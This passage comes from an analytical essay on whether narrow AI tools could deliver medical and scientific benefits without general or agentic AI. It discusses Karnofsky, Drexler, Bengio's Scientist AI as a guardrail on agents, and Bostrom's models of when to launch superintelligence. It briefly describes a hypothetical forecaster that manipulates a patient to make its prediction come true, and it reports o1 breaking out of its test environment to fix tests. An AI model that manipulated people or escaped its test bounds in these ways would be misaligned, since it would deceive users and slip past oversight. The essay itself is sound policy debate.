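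Mercury has no people to do the tasks that machines can't. Signals from Earth take between 4 and 12 minutes to arrive, too long for anyone to guide a repair in real time. A human crew couldn't keep up with the swarm's growth either. If ten people looked after the first square kilometer and the staff grew in proportion to the area, the finished swarm would need tens of millions of times as many people as are alive today. The machines would have to mine, build, repair each other and deal with unforeseen faults with almost no human help. Whether one system did all this or thousands of specialized ones did it together, the whole would count as general AI. This promise depends on general AI more completely than any other about energy or space.

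## Whether narrow tools can do the work of general systems

Unlike machines on Mercury, which would have to work without people, narrow tools in a laboratory or hospital could leave the hardest judgments to scientists and speed up the rest of the work. People have argued for more than a decade about whether "tool AI" could deliver most of what a superintelligence could. But most early defenders of tool AI were arguing against agents, and they accepted very general tools.

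### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky started the debate in May 2012 with a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. His example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by features such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program depends on whether the driver takes the route, so misleading the driver would serve no purpose.

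In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating, from some data, which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then describes that action to its user, along with its likely results and some good alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that any intelligent system has to score its options before it acts on one. If so, programmers could replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. A tool for Alzheimer's research would rank possible drugs and explain the ranking, and a company would decide which to make.

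Some people expected AGI to emerge from software that rewrites itself and becomes an agent along the way. He replied that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a better tool. Others worried that a tool would start acting in the world to collect data. He proposed that the tool work from fixed data and recommend what to collect next, and said people could stop checking a type of request once requests of that type had proved reliable. If somebody built agents anyway to gain power, he thought the remedy was security measures against that person.

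Karnofsky wanted AGI itself to run as a tool. If his proposal works, general AI does not have to be an agent, but it doesn't follow that narrow AI would be enough.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, came closer to arguing for narrow systems. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he proposed starting with a compact program that is very good at learning but knows almost nothing. Developers would teach each copy a single field, so a superhuman aircraft designer would not need to know any politics. They could then link the specialists, as a company combines engineers with different training. He warned that people might also build a risky system from safe components.

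Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied this idea to the whole AI industry. He describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to translate, and its task would end with the translation. In his model, the most important service is developing new services. The systems that do this would interpret a customer's request, suggest a design, build and test it, and improve it after use.

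Drexler argues that anyone able to build a self-improving general agent could more easily use the same technology to build services, so he sees no compelling reason to build the agent. Separate services would also be easier to supervise. If a program that organizes food production called on a service for making nerve poisons, its operators would know that something was wrong. But, like Karnofsky's automated research process, a collection that can develop any service on request counts as general AI. Drexler describes it the same way in his subtitle, "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence".

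The German novelist Karl von Wendt argued for strictly narrow AI in 2023. He accepted that a superintelligence could do things that no network of narrow systems could, and that building many specialized systems might be harder and more expensive. But he thinks nobody knows how to control a self-improving AGI, and that controlling one may be impossible. Since he considers the alternative a probable catastrophe, narrow AI doesn't have to match a superintelligence to be the better choice. He points out that today's technology is already specialized, since cars can't fly and helicopters are impractical for trips to the supermarket, yet the modern world would look magical to someone from the 17th century. He expects specialized AI to make cures for most diseases possible.

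Von Wendt's comparison shows how far specialized machines can go, but people with general intelligence designed all of them. He also gives no dates, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect the cures to arrive decades later than with a safe superintelligence.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, made the most developed recent proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). His "Scientist AI" has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, so the system might report a 70 percent chance that a protein contributes to a disease. Bengio wants it to speed up research and to check the behavior of AI agents built by others.

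In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million. Anthropic hoped to raise more than a thousand times either amount in its share sale. LawZero planned to start with open-source models, show that its method works, and persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

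LawZero's main published progress is a mathematical safety argument, announced on July 2, 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The argument relies on two design choices. Developers teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their goals. They also never reward it for what happens after people hear its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. It is not yet known whether a large neural network meets those conditions.

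By January 2026 Bengio was "very convinced" that AI without hidden goals is possible, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), though most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents. In November, Be Giant presented Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio thinks such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. Scientist AI would therefore exist alongside general agents, at least at first, and it would be general too, since it is meant to answer questions about anything. Bengio's proposal, like Karnofsky's, is a reason to think that cures may not require autonomous AI.

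### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in June 2012. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he argued that designing tools and making them safe poses similar difficulties.

Yudkowsky argues that Google Maps can easily calculate the length of any route, but a system looking for a cure cannot consider every possible action. It has to choose which ones to examine, so its answer depends on its search method as well as on the goal. He compares this with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but researchers needed about 30 years to find a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outperformed researchers at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be very powerful even if it only displayed answers.

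He then points out that those answers would be hard to check. A chess program can justify a move only with billions of possible continuations, and nobody can tell from a DNA sequence alone whether the resulting protein will cure cancer. If developers want explanations that people understand, the system must choose its words by predicting how they will affect people, which is already a way of influencing the world. To adapt one of his examples, suppose developers reward a system whenever its forecasts come true. It might tell a patient that her illness is hopeless, and the forecast would come true if she then gave up treatment and died.

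Yudkowsky thought a tool might turn out to be the best design, but that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. His reply therefore casts doubt on how safe a tool would be, but not on what it could do for medicine.

Bengio's consequence invariance is meant to solve the problem in the patient example, since the system would gain nothing from making its own forecast come true. Medicine also has a way to handle the problem of checking, because a company can test a drug without understanding the reasoning behind it, though a trial may miss a rare side effect. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. People have no comparable way to test a plan for reorganizing a whole economy.

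Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes another way a tool could become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the most effective plan that uses only the resources they control, which include the tool itself. The best plan for curing a disease may be to let the tool run the laboratories directly. The user can refuse, or rule out such plans in advance, but a company whose rivals are moving faster might be tempted to accept.

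### Whether agents work and learn better

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are more useful than tools because people want results, not advice, and because waiting for a person's approval takes time. If a person causes half of the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the human partner was valuable at first, but by Gwern's account, teams increasingly lost from about 2007 because their human members made mistakes.

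The delay from waiting for a scientist's approval matters much less when an experiment is slow. Suppose a round of laboratory work takes four weeks and a scientist then spends a day deciding whether to approve the next one. Removing the scientist shortens each round from 29 days to 28, which speeds up the work by less than 4 percent. A laboratory that ran thousands of experiments at once would need many scientists to approve them, so an agent could still save it a lot of money, but the agent would not bring any one cure much sooner.

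Gwern also claims that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to try can learn from less data. He argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when to hold back, because it can imitate a tool by only answering questions.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory wants to find a drug's lowest effective dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests evenly spaced doses, it needs about 1,000 tests. If it tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and so on, it needs only ten. But it must wait for each result before choosing the next dose. If each test takes four weeks, the ten tests take 40 weeks, while the 1,000 evenly spaced tests could all run at once and finish in four.

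| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All doses at once | About 1,000 | 4 weeks |
| 32 doses, then 32 more in the right interval | 64 | 8 weeks |
| One dose at a time, halving the range | 10 | 40 weeks |

Choosing experiments well saves money and animals, and it saves time when a laboratory cannot run everything at once, which is usually the case. But a tool can recommend the next dose just as well as an agent, and a technician can carry out the test. Many of the actions Gwern lists are similarly modest. For example, a program can select training examples or spend longer on a hard question without running a laboratory unsupervised.

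One of Gwern's best examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned to play like a professional from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and discovering positions that people had never reached. Its success is evidence that systems learn well by trying things, but not that they need to be general, since AlphaGo played only Go.

The first large language models fitted neither side's expectations. They learned mostly by predicting fixed collections of text, and they became very general but did little on their own. Developers have since trained models extensively by trial and error, especially in mathematics and programming, which has made them much better at both. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a more recent statement of Yudkowsky's position. It warns that such training also makes models behave more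 like agents, whether or not their makers want that. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also says that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them.

Anyone with good tools can probably turn them into an agent. The online comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes this point and quotes a later post in which Drexler says he does not mean to disregard worries about agents. Companies may well build agents for these reasons. Like the claim that general AI is inevitable, that is a forecast about companies. It does not show whether a cure would arrive much later if they built only tools.

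### Who would know which tools to build

Another objection to narrow AI is that people would not know which specialized systems to build. A tool that predicts protein shapes is only useful if somebody has realized that shapes matter and that a program could learn to predict them. The tools that would cure Alzheimer's may answer questions nobody has thought to ask.

When a reader raised this objection, von Wendt replied that an AGI only as intelligent as a person would not be much better than people at finding the right questions, and that a superintelligence might be, but would also be more dangerous. He overlooks numbers and speed. Millions of AI researchers of ordinary talent, working at many times human speed, would consider far more questions than human biologists can. Drexler answers the objection with a service that develops new services. It could suggest new tools as well as build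 them, but a service that could do this across all of science would itself supply the general intelligence that narrow tools are said to lack.

The history of successful tools is more reassuring. Biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for about half a century before AlphaFold, and physicists already knew that plasmas were hard to control. In both cases people knew what they needed long before they could build it. CRISPR better supports the objection, since the biologists who found it were not looking for a gene editor. Narrow tools therefore suit problems that scientists can already state, but much of Alzheimer's research is still about identifying the problem.

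The number of tools is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose that a century of biology would require a thousand of them, and that each would take 30 specialists three years to build. Building them all over a decade would take 9,000 people working full time, or about one in a thousand of the world's researchers. The data would cost far more. By a common estimate, each structure in the Protein Data Bank cost about $100,000 to measure, so the roughly 170,000 that AlphaFold learned from cost about $17 billion. A thousand such datasets would cost $17 trillion. The case for general AI would be much stronger if it could make do with less data by reasoning across fields, but if it needs the same measurements, most of that cost would remain.

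### General models overtake specialized ones in mathematics

Mathematics gives the best evidence that a general system can replace a specialized one. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had learned by attempting millions of problems and keeping what worked. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on a single problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

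A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its own. Google's model was general, but the company had given it extra training in mathematics. A specialized system from the start-up Harmonic also solved five problems and proved its answers in Lean. General models had matched the specialized systems, and they no longer needed people to translate the questions.

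OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and on October 6 it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web. The manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

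Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. If a computer accepts such a proof, mathematicians only have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. They have to read the manuscripts without Lean proofs in the usual way, and OpenAI warns that these could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but it waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a proof, so it could not award the prize before late 2028. It is too early to treat all 722 manuscripts as established mathematics, though it would be surprising if none of the important ones held up.

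Even if most of the results are correct, they support the case for broad ability much more than the case for autonomy. A model that writes proofs for mathematicians is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It may have learned like one of Gwern's agents, by trying millions of steps and seeing which worked, but people can use its proofs without giving it control of anything outside the computer. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders also can't tell how heavily the company specialized it for mathematics.

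### Specialized models keep their lead in proteins and weather

General models have made no comparable advance in protein structure. In the field's main blind contest, researchers predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The leading teams in the 2024 round built on versions of AlphaFold. Isomorphic's newer software is also specialized. A general model can run such a program and explain its output, but the specialized program still makes the prediction.

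Narrow tools also work well for weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it was more accurate than the best conventional forecasting system on about 90 percent of the measures in its test. The European weather center that runs that conventional system put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025. Microsoft's Aurora is broader. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of atmospheric data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Breadth evidently helps, but Aurora still works within one field.

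Narrow tools suit protein and weather prediction partly because the answers are sets of numbers. Little of what a language model learns from books and websites would improve a forecast of air pressure. Training on a wide range of text probably helps much more in mathematics, where ideas are written in words and symbols and a proof may depend on a technique from a distant branch of the subject.

### Cheap answers and slow experiments

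These fields also differ in how easy it is to check an answer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and program search a computer can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, often as soon as it is produced. Systems that produce and score many candidates have therefore improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

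If a check takes one second, one computer can run over 30 million a year. A laboratory whose experiments take four weeks can complete 13 rounds a year. Even with a thousand experiments in each round, it tests only 13,000 candidates.

Laboratory tests are also less reliable than Lean. Suppose that one molecule in a thousand works and the test is wrong 5 percent of the time. Among 1,000 molecules, the test will wrongly approve about 50 and correctly approve at most one. A system trained on the approved molecules without further tests would learn mostly from mistakes. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so a model that writes proofs can train on the ones Lean accepts with little risk of learning from errors.

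AI has done best where it could either check new answers easily or learn from many old ones. General models took the lead where answers were easy to check, as in mathematics, while specialized models kept it where there were many old answers, as in weather forecasting and protein research. Weather forecasts take days to check, but forecasters can test a new program at once against decades of stored records, and protein researchers had the Protein Data Bank. Most of the promised cures offer neither advantage, because nobody has a large collection of successful cures for Alzheimer's and each new attempt takes years to judge. The results in mathematics and AlphaFold's success with proteins are therefore equally weak evidence that either general or narrow AI would cure such diseases.

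Zitnik proposes that AI systems reason about biological data over days to months, continually compare hypotheses with new results, and record which result came from which hypothesis, while scientists choose the experiments. Such a system would have to be fairly general within biology, but it would not have to run the laboratory.

### Misuse of narrow tools in biology

People can use an AI system to do harm even if the system has no goals of its own. Nielsen (2024) observes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps a chemist avoid them, but it could also help someone who is looking for a poison. Tools that design proteins or predict how viruses behave raise the same problem. Drexler lists help for "bad actors" among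 the risks of the AI services he describes, and von Wendt names weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of narrow AI.

Narrow tools are in one respect harder to control than general models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and can also monitor its use for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A program that only turns one string of letters into another receives no information about why its user wants the result. Many biology models are also small enough to run on a laboratory's own machines, and once a developer releases one for anyone to download, nobody can take it back.

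The user of a narrow tool has to know what to ask, how to interpret the output and how to do the laboratory work. A general model could supply much of that knowledge to somebody without training. Narrow tools therefore mainly increase what experts can do, while general models could increase the number of people who can do harm. A capable agent that ran the narrow tools itself might have both effects. Avoiding general AI would prevent that combination, but the narrow tools would still exist.

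Some developers have trained their models without data on viruses that infect people. This makes the models less useful for causing harm, but also less useful for designing vaccines and antiviral drugs, which are among the benefits narrow AI is supposed to deliver. Other developers could keep their models on their own servers and give access only to researchers whose identity they have checked. Von Wendt concedes that controlling narrow AI means controlling the people who develop and apply it, which he considers difficult but probably not impossible.

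## The argument that delay costs lives

Even if narrow tools are safer than general AI, choosing them could be a terrible mistake if they deliver the same cures decades later. People who want superintelligence soon often make this point by counting deaths:

- About 170,000 people die every day.
- Superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths.
- Nothing else would prevent them as soon.
- Every day of delay in building it therefore costs many thousands of lives.

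The daily figure is sound and comes to about 62 million deaths a year. The claim that superintelligence would prevent most of them is a forecast, and some of them could be prevented without it. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, about 13,000 a day, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, such as malaria, diarrhea and complications of birth. Superintelligence might make clinics and clean water cheaper, but governments and donors could pay for them now. The claim that nothing else would work as soon depends on how much medicine would improve without general AI.

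The argument also leaves out the chance that superintelligence kills people. Anyone who thinks it might kill everyone needs to know how large a risk is worth taking, and a count of daily deaths isn't enough to work that out.

### Who makes the argument

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths a blocked AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". His examples of preventable deaths include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Better driving software could prevent many of the crashes without being superintelligent, so his examples support work on AI in general more than they support building superintelligence.

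Company leaders usually make this argument by promising cures. Amodei, for example, tells the story of his father, who died shortly before effective hepatitis C drugs arrived. Slightly faster research would probably have saved him. But chemists developed those drugs without general AI, and more money or quicker trials might also have made them available sooner.

Officials talk more about competition than about deaths. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that restricting AI now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, promised new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and called on the United States to achieve global dominance in AI.

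The promise of medical benefits often appears alongside the argument that countries are in a race to develop AI. In another essay from 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Amodei argued similarly in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that stopping or substantially slowing the technology was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going.

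The claim that a pause would cause deaths by delaying cures fits badly with the claim that a rival would build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States pauses for two years and China builds superintelligence on schedule. If the Chinese system cures cancer, the cure arrives on time and hardly any cancer patients die because of the American pause. If the pause does delay the cure by two years, then no rival was going to deliver it sooner. Both claims can still hold if the rival would be slower, would keep the cure for itself, or would build a more dangerous system. These are serious possibilities, but the last is a concern about safety and control, which doesn't depend on how many people die of cancer each day.

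### Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the delay argument. Unlike Andreessen, Bostrom allows for a large risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He is replying partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette used by other critics. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill them soon anyway.

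He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. He leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

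(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general version uses the yearly mortality hazard, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so the figures above correspond to *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better when the risk is below

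1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97 to almost 99 percent. If superintelligence only extends people's remaining years from 40 to 60, without making life better, the threshold is 33 percent.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents. But the 97 percent threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, his medium rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The threshold then falls to 44 percent. That is still an enormous risk to accept, but someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent would now decide against developing superintelligence.

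### How long to wait

In reality people can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and shrinks at a steady rate *r*, so that at time *t* it is *P*(*t*) = *p*e^(−*rt*). If everyone waits until time *t*, their expected remaining years are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the life people can expect while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

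*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or immediately if this is negative. The table gives some of his results. Safety progress of 10 percent a year means that the risk falls by a tenth of its current value, for example from 20 percent to 18.

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
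| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. In the discussion under the paper's forum version, a reader recalculated the results and found the mistake. The formula confirms the correction.

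Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it barely improves, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety.

Bostrom also tries settings he considers more realistic, with a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good after the launch, and people who value each additional year somewhat less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, even though the launch would still have a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

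### Moving fast and then pausing

Nobody can yet launch the kind of system Bostrom has in mind, so he separates the time until developers have a working AGI from any pause before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help with their work.

In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. At these rates, the risk drops by almost half in the first 1.3 years, which explains why the best pause is so often exactly 1.3 years.

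Bostrom describes the best timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development of AGI followed by a pause before launch. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk now stands at 20 percent, falling by 5 percent a year. If developers can't change the arrival date, the best pause is about nine months. If they can speed up as much as they like, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

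One commenter called this plan the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film, because it means accelerating toward the cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. The plan works only if researchers learn much faster at the end and somebody then stops. Bostrom's rates of progress are assumptions, since nobody has had an AGI to study. He also notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for 1.3 years, its rivals will overtake it unless they pause too.

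He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers then do better by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing than by setting a launch date in advance. In one example, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

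### When other medicine improves

The simplest model assumes that medicine never improves without superintelligence, and so that nothing else would save people as soon. If narrow AI and ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to *L* years, the threshold would be 1 − *L*/1,400. For *L* = 100 it is still 93 percent, so better medicine barely changes the decision as long as superintelligence offers more than a thousand years of life. If it offered fewer, the same improvement in medicine would matter far more.

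| Remaining years without superintelligence | Superintelligence gives 60 years | 120 years | 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 67% | 97% |
| 50 | 17% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 100 | 0% | 17% | 93% |

The 120-year column roughly matches Amodei's lifespan of 150 for a person who is now 30. If superintelligence and narrow AI both offer only 60 years, no risk is worth taking for the sake of a longer life. Curing cancer and heart disease would add less than ten years, so only a treatment that slows or reverses aging could bring anyone close to the right-hand column. The high thresholds therefore depend on such a treatment, which is the most speculative of the medical promises.

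Better medicine has a larger effect on timing. Differentiating *E*(*t*) shows that waiting raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

The first term is the loss from waiting a year, since a share *m*₀ of people die in that year who would otherwise have had a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. The small second term counts the year of waiting as a year of life. With Bostrom's figures and a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 1.9 percentage points a year. If better medicine halves *m*₀, the threshold drops to 0.9 points.

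With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, halving *m*₀ lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 6.6 years. Medicine could come close to halving the death rate without doing anything about aging. In the United States, cancer and heart disease together cause about 40 percent of all deaths. If curing both cut *m*₀ by that much, the best delay in this example would be about 5 years. Narrow AI could therefore make a longer wait worthwhile without matching superintelligence.

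Bostrom concedes that a medical breakthrough before AGI, especially an effective treatment for aging, could make the best launch date for AGI considerably later, and that the breakthrough could come from narrower AI or from no AI at all. Even before a treatment was available, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most people could expect to live that long.

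He also calculates what happens if the death rate falls all the way to 1/1,400 without superintelligence. The table uses his example in which AGI is available now.

| Death rate and discount rate | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present death rate, 3% discount | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Very low death rate, 3% discount | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Very low death rate, 1.5% discount | 5.1 years | 15 years | 34 years |

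The waits would be even longer if he didn't assume that life after the launch will be twice as good. That improvement would give even people with almost no risk of dying a reason to launch eventually.

Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter found this strange, because the paper varies almost everything else and Bostrom admits that the answer would change his conclusion. Bostrom replied in the forum that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no numbers, but took this as one more reason to delay any pause for as long as possible.

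### The death rate Bostrom uses

His calculations also overstate the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be 205 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. The two numbers differ because most people alive today are fairly young. They have about 40 years left on average, but very few of them will die next year.

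Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how many people die during the wait, so the lower death rate is the right one for a delay of a few years. At that rate, and with a risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 0.5 percentage points a year. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 11 years if the death rate stays constant. In practice it would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people alive now would rise as they aged.

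The condition also gives very different answers for people of different ages.

| Who | Chance of dying within a year | Waiting pays if a 20% risk falls each year by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | Any amount |
| World population, actual deaths | 0.76% | 0.5 points |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 1.9 points |
| 84-year-old American | 7.5% | 5.9 points |

Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, so he thinks giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch. He rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. That view would favor the young and a much longer wait. He suspects that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

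### Trials after a launch

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide. In his models, though, the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully, even though its treatments should have to go through trials too.

Developing a drug takes 12 years on average. If the first rejuvenation treatments took that long to reach patients after the launch, about a quarter of the people alive at the launch would die before then, at Bostrom's death rate. Life expectancy after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,050, but the threshold would drop only from 97 to 96 percent. Slow trials alone hardly change the condition for waiting either, because postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatments by a year.

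They do weaken his reason for discounting medicine from narrower AI. If a superintelligence designs a treatment in 2035 and the trials take 12 years, patients receive it in 2047. If biologists with narrow tools design an equally good treatment in 2040, patients receive it in 2052, so the superintelligence's lead is five years with or without the trials.

A superintelligence might design treatments so powerful, such as one that greatly reversed aging, that short trials would be enough. But regulators could act just as fast if people found such a treatment with narrow tools. Governments could also use a pause to speed up trials, so that any treatment would reach patients sooner after its discovery.

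Bostrom mentions that medical breakthroughs might come from specialized uses of AGI that don't require full deployment. During the final pause in his plan, developers could use the finished system to work on aging while keeping it under close control. If they could do this safely, the pause would cause far fewer deaths than his main calculations suggest.

### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his views on AI, but finds the paper appalling. His main objection is that it counts only people alive today. He calls the passage that sets this limit a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the recommendations as mere results of a calculation while policymakers read them as advice.

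The restriction surprised many readers because of Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which also begins with the lives lost to delay, but on a vastly larger scale. He estimated that if humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, every second of delay would mean the loss of at least 100 trillion possible human lives. He concluded that anyone who gives those possible people full weight should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a long delay would lose only a small fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose them all. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

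In the basic 2026 model, at a risk of 20 percent, the same percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. The two results are compatible because they include different people. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that those who care only about existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion.

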